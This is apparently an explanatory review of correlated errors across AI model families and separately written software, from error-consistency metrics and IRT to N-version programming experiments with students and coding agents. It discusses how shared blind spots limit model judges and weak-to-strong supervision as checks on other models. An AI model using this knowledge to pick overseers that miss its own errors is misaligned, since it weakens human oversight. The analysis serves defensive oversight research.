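# Shared per-example difficulty across AI model families and its use in oversight

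## What it means for models to share difficulty, and how it is measured

When one language model (a system that produces text, such as those behind chatbots) gets a test question wrong, models from other developers are more likely than usual to get it wrong too, often with the same wrong answer. Researchers call this pattern correlated errors, error consistency or model similarity, among other names. It matters more now that developers use AI models to grade, check and train other AI models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out that all these uses assume the checking model and the checked model fail differently, and that hardly anyone tests this assumption.

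Most of the tools for measuring shared difficulty are older than the models. Psychologists and doctors developed ways to tell whether two raters agree more often than they would by chance, and educational examiners learned to estimate a question's difficulty from the students who miss it.

### The response matrix

Both traditions start from a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. An item is one test question, image, claim or prompt. Each cell holds 1 if the model got the item right and 0 if it did not. Here is an invented example.

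| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-small | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A-large | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of models that fail | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Item difficulty is how likely the models in a stated group are to fail an item, and the bottom row gives the simplest estimate of it. The difficulty of an item can change with the group. Item 3 has a difficulty of 0.5 among all four models, but 1 among developer A's models and 0 among the other two. Item 6 is the only item that all four models fail, so the all-wrong rate, the share of items that every model in the group fails, is one in six. Overall scores don't show which items a model fails. A-large and B both score three out of six, but A-large fails item 3 and B fails item 4.

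A-small and A-large belong to one model family, meaning a group of models from one developer or built on one base model. These two definitions can group models differently, since a company may build on a base model that another company has published. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore recorded the company and the base architecture separately.

Real response matrices are much larger. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses one with 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Safety results can be put in the same format. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix of 81 models and 398 items from HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. An entry is 1 only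 if two grading models both gave the response a perfect safety score. Any bias in the graders therefore carries over into the matrix, and a harmful response that both graders passed would count as a success.

Shared difficulty matters for red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that its developer can fix the faults. If models fail on the same inputs, a prompt that made one misbehave is a promising one to try on the next. Shared difficulty also matters for choosing test questions. A designer who knows from earlier models which questions are hard, and which ones separate strong models from weak ones, may be able to measure a new model with far fewer questions. Finally, it matters for supervision, both by model judges, which are language models that grade or check another model's output, and in weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model (the student) learns from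 labels that a weaker model (the supervisor) produced. Researchers use weak-to-strong training as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

### Failing together and answering alike

Two models can fail the same item without giving the same answer. Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is A. If one model picks B and the other picks C, both are wrong, but anyone who compares their answers can see that they disagree and investigate. If both pick B, comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error.

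Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate how often two models fail together from how often their wrong answers match. Among cases where at least one model is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer equals J × E. J is the chance that both are wrong given that at least one is, and E is the chance that their wrong answers match given that both are wrong.

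J is what matters for red-teaming and for choosing test items, since an item that both models get wrong is hard for both, whatever answers they give. E also matters for a model judge or a panel of voting models, because errors go unnoticed only when they match. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so models that both get it wrong always give the same answer, and E is always 1.

### Correcting for chance

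Raw agreement, the share of items that two models both get right or both get wrong, is a misleading measure of similarity because accurate models agree often even when their failures are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy agree on only 50%. Ranking pairs of models by raw agreement would therefore largely mean ranking them by accuracy.

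Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, removed the part due to chance. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks make the same mistakes as people, and they proposed a score that they named error consistency:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of items on which the two models are both right or both wrong. "Expected" is the share on which independent models with the same accuracies would match, which is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) for accuracies a₁ and a₂. The subtraction removes the agreement expected by chance, and the division rescales the result so that a perfect match gives 1. A value of 0 means the models match as often as independent ones would, and a negative value means each tends to succeed where the other fails. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between human raters, applied to whether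 each answer is right or wrong instead of to the answers themselves.

If two models each fail 100 of 1,000 items independently, they should share about 10 failures. If they instead share 55, at least one model fails 145 items and both pass the other 855, so they agree on 855 + 55 = 910 items. Observed agreement is 0.91, expected agreement is 0.82, and k = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Raw agreement is only nine points above chance, even though the models share more than five times as many failures as expected by chance.

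Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two equally accurate models, k is the share of responses one model would have to copy from the other to produce the observed match, if it answered independently the rest of the time. In the example, a k of 0.5 corresponds to copying on half the items, which yields 50 shared failures, and chance adds 5 on the other half.

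A second measure comes from ordinary statistics. Write 1 for each failure and 0 for each success, and compute the correlation between the two models' columns of ones and zeros. With error rates e₁ and e₂, this error correlation is

ρ = (share of items both fail − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

In the example ρ = (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5, the same as k, and the two always coincide when the error rates are equal. Geirhos and his co-authors preferred kappa on the ground that a correlation is not a proper measure of agreement. The correlation has a practical advantage, though. Gorbett and her or his co-authors' formula turns it around, so that anyone who knows two error rates and ρ can work out how often both models fail:

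share of items both fail = e₁e₂ + ρ · √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

Two models' accuracies alone don't determine the share of items that both get wrong. For models with error rates of 10% and 5%, Gorbett and colleagues calculate that this share could be 0.5% if the errors are independent and as much as 5% if the weaker model also fails on every item the better one gets wrong.

Neither score can reach 1 when the two models differ in accuracy. If one model fails 10% of items and the other 30%, their failures overlap most when the second model fails every item that the first one fails. Even then, k is only 0.41 and ρ only 0.51. Gorbett and colleagues correct for this by dividing ρ by the highest value that the error rates permit, so that 1 means the greatest possible overlap.

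The ceiling changes how one reads the original results. Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The k between ResNet-50, a standard image network, and the human viewers was 0.068, compared with 0.331 among the viewers themselves. But the viewers named the shape correctly about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%. Accuracies that far apart cap k at about 0.12, so the low figure partly reflects the gap in accuracy. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later, larger set of such comparisons and concluded that the difference between people and machines is probably real, but that many reported differences between vision models are not statistically significant. Small samples are a large part of the problem. Even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval around k is about 0.2 wide.

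### Different wrong answers, and confidence

Error consistency has two further flaws, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) set out to fix in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. First, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong but never give the same wrong answer are scored as perfectly consistent. Second, it ignores confidence, so models that put 99% and 51% of their probability on the same option are treated as identical, while models that put 51% and 49% on it are treated as opposites.

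Their replacement is CAPA, or Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It keeps the form of the earlier score and redefines both ingredients. For a multiple-choice test:

- observed = the average over items of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o), where the sum runs over the answer options o, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o
- expected = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) · w, where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that each model gives to the correct option, and w is the average over items of 1 / (number of options − 1)
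- CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed term is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. In the expected term, m₁m₂ is the chance that independent models agree on the right option. The rest is the chance that they pick the same wrong option, if each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

Goel and colleagues give an example in which two models answer two questions with two options each. The first model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one question and 0.8 and 0.2 on the other; the second assigns 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.6 and 0.4. Both choose the first option each time, which is right for one question and wrong for the other, so their error consistency is 1.00. CAPA is only 0.21, with an observed term of 0.61 and an expected term of about 0.51, because neither model puts enough probability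 on its choices for the match to show much similarity.

In the earlier example of 1,000 items, CAPA depends on how often the two models give the same wrong answer. Suppose the questions have four options and only the chosen answers are known, so each choice counts as a probability of 1. If the models give the same wrong answer on 33 of their 55 shared failures, CAPA is 0.40. If their wrong answers match on all 55, it is 0.52, and if they match on none, it is 0.22. Even then it is above zero because the models still succeed together more often than independent models would. CAPA therefore measures overall similarity, and measuring only matching mistakes requires a narrower metric. Goel and colleagues used CAPA and reported that similarity rises with capability.

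The narrower measure, same-answer agreement, is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This is the E of Tieman and Markou's product, and in the example it is 33 / 55 = 0.6. Kim and colleagues use it as their main measure on multiple-choice tests. Its chance level depends on the number of options. Models that guessed evenly among the wrong options would agree one time in three on a four-option test. Where questions have different numbers of options, the baseline is the average of 1 / (options − 1). For one test in their study, where most questions have ten options, this is 0.127. A same-answer agreement of 0.42 would be modestly above chance on the four-option test and more than three times chance on the test with mostly ten options.

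Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so assuming even guessing underestimates how often two models' errors match by chance. Tieman and Markou therefore estimate chance from the models themselves. For each pair among their 38 models, they measure how often the other 36 give the same wrong answer to a question. A score measured against even guessing shows whether two models' mistakes match at all. Measuring against the other models' mistakes instead shows whether the pair is more alike than models in general, and excludes errors that every model makes. This second baseline is right for picking the least similar pair from a group, but too forgiving for judging whether a second model is a safe check, because two models can score zero and still make a great many identical errors.

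### Difficulty on a scale

The measures so far compare models two at a time. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, uses the whole matrix at once and estimates the difficulty of every item together with the ability of every model. In the notation of *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), the one-parameter version is

P(model i answers item j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

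Here θᵢ is the ability of model i, and bⱼ is the difficulty of item j on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a model one unit above has a 73% chance.

The two-parameter version adds the discrimination of the item, aⱼ, a positive number for how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker models:

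P(model i answers item j correctly) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

With a discrimination of 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a model one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, those rates are 62% and 38%, so the item gives little evidence of which model is better. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) found that many items with low discrimination have wrong answer keys.

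IRT provides another explanation for the 55 failures that the two models share. If 53 of the 1,000 items are so hard that every model fails them, and each model also fails a random 5% of the other 947, then each model fails about 100 items and any two share about 55. Here k is again 0.5, although no two models are more alike than any other two. Replacing the second model would remove the overlap if it came from copying, but not if it came from hard items. Distinguishing these explanations requires results from many models on the same items, because k for a single pair is the same in both cases.

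IRT assumes that one ability scale is enough, so once a model's ability is known, its success on one item should carry no further information about its success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this can fail even for language models that remember nothing between questions, because two items may both draw on a skill that the ability scale leaves out. The assumption also has a testable consequence. As Luo and colleagues note, both formulas give the model with the higher ability a better chance on every item.

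Real models do not follow that rule. Luo and colleagues compare two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that differ by 17 correct answers out of 5,761. On 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, one version leads by about 30 percentage points where the correct option is A, and the other leads by about 35 where it is C. A preference for certain letters is not really a difference in knowledge, and it may explain much of what a single scale misses on multiple-choice tests. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked in the answers of 24 models for patterns beyond overall skill. The largest pattern was a letter preference that came mostly from one small model, and the rest was borderline statistically significant.

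The case against a single scale is stronger for safety tests. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models with one scale and with several to the HarmBench matrix and compared how well they predicted results held back from the fitting. The best one-scale model, which also allowed for lucky passes, had a log-loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.322. A model with separate scales for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text had a log-loss of 0.258. The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on what an AI model has memorised as well as on how readily it refuses. Separating direct requests from scenarios still improved predictions without the copyright items.

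Hofmann and colleagues compared ways of scaling results from 102 models on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Using one scale per test worked better for them than using a single scale across all six or several scales at once. This suggests that difficulty estimates from earlier models are fairly dependable within a test whose questions are all of one kind. They seem less dependable on a mixed set of harmful prompts, where a red team would most want them.

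### One overlap, two consequences

In the worked example, a tester who runs the second model on the 100 items the first model failed will find 55 failures, compared with about 10 on 100 random items. Starting from the first model's failures therefore avoids most of the testing needed to find the same number of failures at random, and it avoids more when the two models share more failures.

Suppose the second model checks the first on questions where two models that both fail always give the same wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues calculate the share of the better model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing as 1 − (share both fail) / (the lower error rate). Here that is 1 − 0.055 / 0.1, or 45%, whereas an independent model of the same accuracy would expose 90%. At fixed accuracy, each additional shared failure helps the tester predict failures but leaves the checker one fewer error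 to catch. We therefore need evidence on how large the overlap is among real models, and how much of it comes from the items and how much from the pair of models.

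## Why systems built separately fail on the same inputs

Aerospace and railway engineers met this problem in ordinary software decades ago. A spare hardware part protects against wear because two parts seldom wear out at the same moment, but a spare copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original. In N-version programming, proposed in the 1970s, separate teams write several programs from one specification. All the programs run on the same input, and the system accepts the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and Swedish railways used another pair for signalling around Gothenburg.

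The argument for the method depended on programs failing independently, which supporters expected as long as the teams did not communicate. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two programs fail together on one input in a million.

### The Eckhardt-Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs need not fail independently even if the teams writing them work in perfect isolation. Their model treats programs as random draws from the population of all programs that people might write to the specification, and inputs as random draws from those the programs will receive in use. The difficulty function t(x) is the chance that a randomly drawn program fails on input x. This is item difficulty, with inputs as the items and the population of programs as the group.

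Suppose we draw two programs separately and run both on the same input x. Because the draws are independent, the chance that both fail is t(x) · t(x), or t(x)². Averaging over inputs gives the chance that both fail on a random input:

P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

Here E[t] is the average of t over the inputs, which is also the failure rate of an average program. Var(t) is the variance of t, the average squared distance between t and its mean. The second equality rearranges the definition of variance. If failures were independent, the probability of two programs failing together would be just (E[t])². Because variance is never negative, separately written programs fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult.

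Suppose that 90% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.01 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.5. Then:

- E[t] = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059
- (E[t])² ≈ 0.0035
- E[t²] = 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0251

The average program fails on 5.9% of inputs. If programs failed independently, two of them would both fail on 0.35% of inputs, but they both fail on 2.5%, about seven times as many.

The excess arises because a failure makes it more likely that the input is hard. A random input has a 10% chance of being hard. Once the first program has failed, that chance is 0.05 / 0.059, or 85%, and the second program's chance of failing rises from 5.9% to about 43%. Eckhardt and Lee make the same point with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both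 do so 26% of the time instead of 25%.

Failures are correlated only if difficulty varies across inputs. If t were 0.3 for every input, programs would fail often but independently. For two programs drawn at random, the error correlation from the previous section is Var(t) / (E[t](1 − E[t])), which is 0.39 in the example. Programs written separately can therefore have a substantial error correlation.

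Assuming that programs fail independently causes the largest errors when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with four possible programs and five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and causes no failures. An average program fails 0.58% of the time, and both programs in a random pair fail together 0.37% of the time. Multiplying the two failure rates, as if they were independent, gives a joint failure rate of 0.0034%, which is about a hundred times too low.

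### Voting among more versions

Eckhardt and Lee count a vote as failed when most of the programs fail, whether or not their wrong outputs match. They reasoned that a flight-control system with no majority has lost its critical function anyway. If each program fails on input x with probability t, the chance that a majority of three fails is 3t² − 2t³. In the worked example, a single program fails on 5.9% of inputs and the vote fails on 5.0%. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail on only 1.0%. Adding programs doesn't help, because the vote on hard inputs is wrong half the time regardless of the number of programs.

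Adding programs to a vote can raise the failure rate. If the hard inputs have a difficulty of 0.6 instead of 0.5, a single program fails on 6.9% of inputs, a vote of three on 6.5%, and a vote of seven on 7.1%. The rate approaches 10% as the vote grows, because a large enough majority vote is wrong on nearly every hard input. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of model judges.

Voting works much better when no input makes most programs fail, but it still reduces failures less than it would if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee consider a hypothetical population in which no input makes more than 10% of programs fail and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Voting among five versions cuts that rate about a hundredfold, whereas with independent failures it would cut the rate more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, instead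 of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

### Two methods with different difficulties

The model so far draws both programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different development methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

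P(both fail) = E[t_A · t_B] = E[t_A] · E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The covariance between input difficulty for method A and for method B takes the place of the variance. It is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

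If two methods both have the difficulties in the worked example, 0.5 on a tenth of the inputs and 0.01 on the rest, their joint failure rate depends on how much their hard inputs overlap.

| Hard inputs of A and B | Both programs fail on |
|---|---|
| The same inputs | 2.5% of inputs |
| Half of them the same | 1.3% |
| None the same | 0.11% |
| For comparison, independent failures | 0.35% |

Littlewood and Miller derived practical advice from the formal case for diversity. Suppose a system works as long as one of its five versions is right, and the versions can be built with three equally good methods, A, B and C. Spreading the versions as evenly as possible across the methods (AABBC) is better than building three of them with the same method (AAABC). Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule for two-out-of-three votes, and Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can make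 such a vote worse even when the methods are equally reliable.

A different method must also be reliable enough to reduce joint failures. Suppose method B fails on half of all inputs, regardless of how hard they are for method A. The covariance is then zero, but a program made by A and one made by B both fail on 2.95% of inputs, compared with 2.5% for two programs made by A. For the same reason, a weak model whose errors are unrelated to those of the model it checks may be a worse check than a strong model with similar errors.

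Negative covariance may not be common enough to rely on. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation between the difficulty functions of two groups of programmers, and a negative one between human programs and programs with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second comparison rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Engineers can reasonably hope only for a covariance smaller than the variance.

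In recent work, Tieman and Markou try to choose language models that are less likely to fail together. They estimate how differently two models produce their outputs using only the output text, with a compression-based distance corrected for what remains after shuffling the bytes. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, this distance helped predict correlated failure even after accounting for the models' capability and the difference in meaning between their outputs. Groups of models chosen to be far apart also gave the same wrong answer less often than groups of equal capability, and their majority votes were right more often.

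All the formulas give averages over the pairs one might draw. A particular pair may never fail together, even if the average pair often does. A developer who has already picked a model and its checker therefore has to measure that pair rather than rely on the group average.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write the same program in Pascal without discussing it with each other. The program takes simulated radar data, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight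 and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and counted a version as failing an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

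Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

Knight and Leveson's independence model assumed that each program was equally likely to fail on every input, which is a flat difficulty function in Eckhardt and Lee's terms. Ordinary variation in difficulty between inputs would therefore be enough to explain why the model was rejected, without any hidden contact between the students.

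The faults support that reading. About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task called for. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line but did not handle both angles at which they do. Knight and Leveson attributed none of the shared faults to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble and found the answers "surprisingly similar".

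Proponents of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misdescribed their work. They concluded that the method may still help, but that calculations that assume the programs fail independently overstate how much. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same data, the average three-program vote was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some single programs were better than some votes.

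### The same task for coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They used 23 models across five agent systems and had each model attempt the program in three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. They kept the original acceptance test of 200 inputs, which 48 programs passed, and ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

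Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the tenfold excess among the students, but it counts each input once no matter how many programs fail on it, and the agents' failures were far more concentrated. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, an error correlation of 1. Of those 121 pairs, 87 combined programs from different agent systems. The pattern also held within each of the three programming languages, with 419 shared-failure inputs in each.

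Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Testing this requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger for some triangles.

Ron and colleagues trace the shared faults to a few weak points in the specification and suggest using such faults to find ambiguous passages. Their analysis of the code only partly supports this. They identify an ambiguity behind the faults in two other conditions, where the specification leaves open which of two ways the program should measure an angle. But the circle mistake is a wrong shortcut for a task that is clear enough in the specification. Passages where many programs fail are worth rereading, but they may be clearly written and just hard to implement.

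Voting still helped a good deal. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Much of the fall in the average came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures.

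The Eckhardt-Lee model accounts for the rest fairly well. The published counts fit a block of 419 inputs on which 18 of the 48 programs fail, so t is 0.375 there and close to zero elsewhere. The formula 3t² − 2t³ then gives a 32% chance that a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs fails on an input in the block, or about 133 failures on average, close to the 131 observed. No group failed on more than 419 inputs. Voting removed the faults unique to one program, but any group with at least two of the 18 still failed on the shared block.

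That experiment used only one specification, and the agents wrote one program for each combination of model and language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models, 224 contest-style programming problems and five languages. A majority vote among three programs achieved 43% of the gain it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. The share was 44% for five programs, and below 30% when all the programs came from one model. With five programs, voting raised the average chance of passing every test for a problem from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independent failures would have raised it to about 0.95. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

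### A nearly flat difficulty function

Difficulty does not always vary this much. One fairly simple specification had more than 6,000 programs written for it, enough to estimate t(x) directly as the share of programs that failed on each input. t(x) was fairly flat, so a second program would have helped nearly as much as independence predicts. Several different programs still failed on exactly the same inputs, usually because their programmers had made the same common mistake. If different mistakes affect different inputs, the average over all programs can be flat, and the pairs that share a mistake are offset by pairs whose failures overlap less than chance predicts.

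*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Van der Meulen, 2008) used a much larger collection of over 2.5 million programs, which people around the world had submitted to a programming contest site for more than 1,500 problems. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Among reliable programs, adding a second one reduced undetected failures about a hundredfold on average. If failures were independent, the reduction would be larger for any programs that fail on fewer than one input in a hundred. Using different languages (C, C++ and Pascal) reduced failures only a little further, much as it did for the coding agents.

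A likely explanation is that weak programs fail for many unrelated reasons, which spreads their failures over the inputs, while the mistakes left in good programs are the ones that many people make and few tests catch. Knight and Leveson raised a similar possibility for their own data. This may also partly explain why similarity among language models rises with capability, as Goel and colleagues reported. If this is right, a flat difficulty function is most likely among systems that still make many easily avoidable errors, where there is least to gain from it.

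### Difficulty from inside and from outside

In the Eckhardt-Lee model, any two randomly drawn programs fail independently on a fixed input. This follows from the definition of t(x) as the failure rate of the population from which both programs come, not from evidence about how programs behave. Littlewood and colleagues point out that which inputs count as difficult in this sense depends on the process that produces the programs.

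If every developer trained on the same faulty textbook and all the resulting models learned the same false statements, the items about those statements would have a difficulty close to 1 in the response matrix and would raise the all-wrong rate. An analyst who estimated difficulty from that matrix and then adjusted for it would find no remaining correlation between two randomly chosen models. The analyst might conclude that the models share no blind spots and that the same questions are just hard for all of them, even though the questions are hard for them because of a shared blind spot.

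A difficulty estimate based on the models' own failures includes the effects of everything the models have in common. It can still show that some pairs, such as two models from one family, are more alike than others, but it can't show whether the whole group fails on certain items because anyone would find them hard or because the models were built alike.

Answering that question takes a measure of difficulty from outside the group. The error rate of people on the same items is one candidate. Call the outside measure d. The variance of t then splits into two parts:

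Var(t) = Var(E[t | d]) + E[Var(t | d)]

The first part comes from differences in average difficulty between items with different values of d. The second part is the variation in t among items that the outside measure rates as equally hard. Only the second part is evidence of errors shared beyond difficulty.

Suppose that in the worked example people find 20% of the inputs hard, including all of the 10% on which the programs fail half the time. The programs' average failure rate is 25.5% on the inputs people find hard and 1% on the rest. If we use only these two averages, we would expect both programs to fail on 1.3% of inputs, compared with 0.35% when assuming independence and a true figure of 2.5%. Human difficulty therefore explains a little under half of the excess, and the remainder comes from inputs that are harder for the programs than for people.

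Even that remainder does not prove a shared defect, because a crude outside measure misses some real difficulty, which then stays in the remainder. The software experiments contain only rough measures of this kind. One is the students' reports of what had troubled them, which came from their own experience and not from the test results. Nogueira and colleagues used another when they analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately, so that a few awkward inputs would not dominate the comparison. Neither measure is fine enough to make the split described above.

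Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Difficulty from inside suits a red team that wants to predict where the next model will fail, or anyone who only needs to know how often a random pair from the group will fail together, because these predictions work whatever made the items hard. Someone who wants to reduce the overlap needs to know the cause. If the specification or the question is unclear, rewriting it may help every model. If the models learned the same mistake from the same data, a model with different training may have the different difficulty function required by Littlewood and Miller's formula. Records of existing models can provide some evidence of the cause, but a researcher who trains the models can vary what they share and see how their errors change.

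## Training experiments with image classifiers

Image classifiers suit training experiments because a researcher can train dozens of them from scratch, change one thing at a time and record which images each one gets right. Most experiments use ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, or CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have much smaller pictures in 10 and 100 classes. Researchers vary the architecture (how a network's layers are arranged), the random seed (which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images), the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the training data. The main studies date from 2019 to 2024, and their networks are small by today's standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed their findings on new kinds of images and newer models.

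### A shared learning order

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 22 of the older and weaker AlexNet, and 6 of DenseNet. They then followed every image through training. Their measure, TP-agreement (short for true-positive agreement), is the share of networks that classify an image correctly after e epochs, or passes through the training data:

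TP-agreement of image x = (1/N) · Σ 1[network i classifies x correctly after e epochs]

This is 1 minus the item difficulty, where the group is the N networks of one architecture. Its average over all epochs is the accessibility score, which is high for images that the networks learn early.

Within a few epochs, nearly all the copies got an image right or nearly all got it wrong, and training moved images from the second group to the first. If the networks had learned independently, the TP-agreement of most images would have been near the average accuracy. The accessibility scores of two sets of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, even though AlexNet ends with an error rate of 45% and ResNet-50 with 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

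Hacohen and colleagues split a training set at random and trained separate networks on each part. Networks trained on different parts still learned the test images in almost the same order.

The pattern weakened or disappeared when they changed the data or the learning method enough.

| Data | What they compared | Shared order |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 and AlexNet | Strong (0.87) |
| Artificial striped patches in 12 overlapping classes | 100 copies of a small convolutional network | Mostly absent |
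| Points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds | 100 copies of a simple network | Absent |
| Photographs of small mammals with shuffled labels | 100 copies of a small convolutional network | Absent |
| CIFAR-10 | AdaBoost and a small convolutional network | Weak (0.35) |
| CIFAR-10, with AdaBoost using features from a trained network | AdaBoost and a small convolutional network | Almost none (0.05) |

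The networks trained on shuffled labels still reached 100% accuracy on their training images, but each memorised them in a different order, so the usual training method does not produce a common order by itself. The data does not fix the order either, because AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in a different order from the networks. The correlation between the two orders was weak, and AdaBoost's much lower accuracy on raw pixels does not explain this, because better features raised its accuracy and lowered the correlation further.

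*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) proposes that an image is easy if its gradient points the same way as those of many other images. An image's gradient is the change in the weights that would most reduce the error on that image. At each training step, the network follows the average of these gradients, so changes that help many images add up, while changes that help only one are mostly lost. With shuffled labels, the images have little in common for the network to learn, so no image is easier to learn than the others.

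To test this, they built one dataset of images that ResNet-50 reliably learns early and another of images it learns late. The gradients of the early images were indeed more alike. But when they trained a network on one image at a time, it fitted early and late images equally fast. So an image's difficulty depends largely on what else is in the training set. A network trained only on late images classified 17% of new early images correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on other early images.

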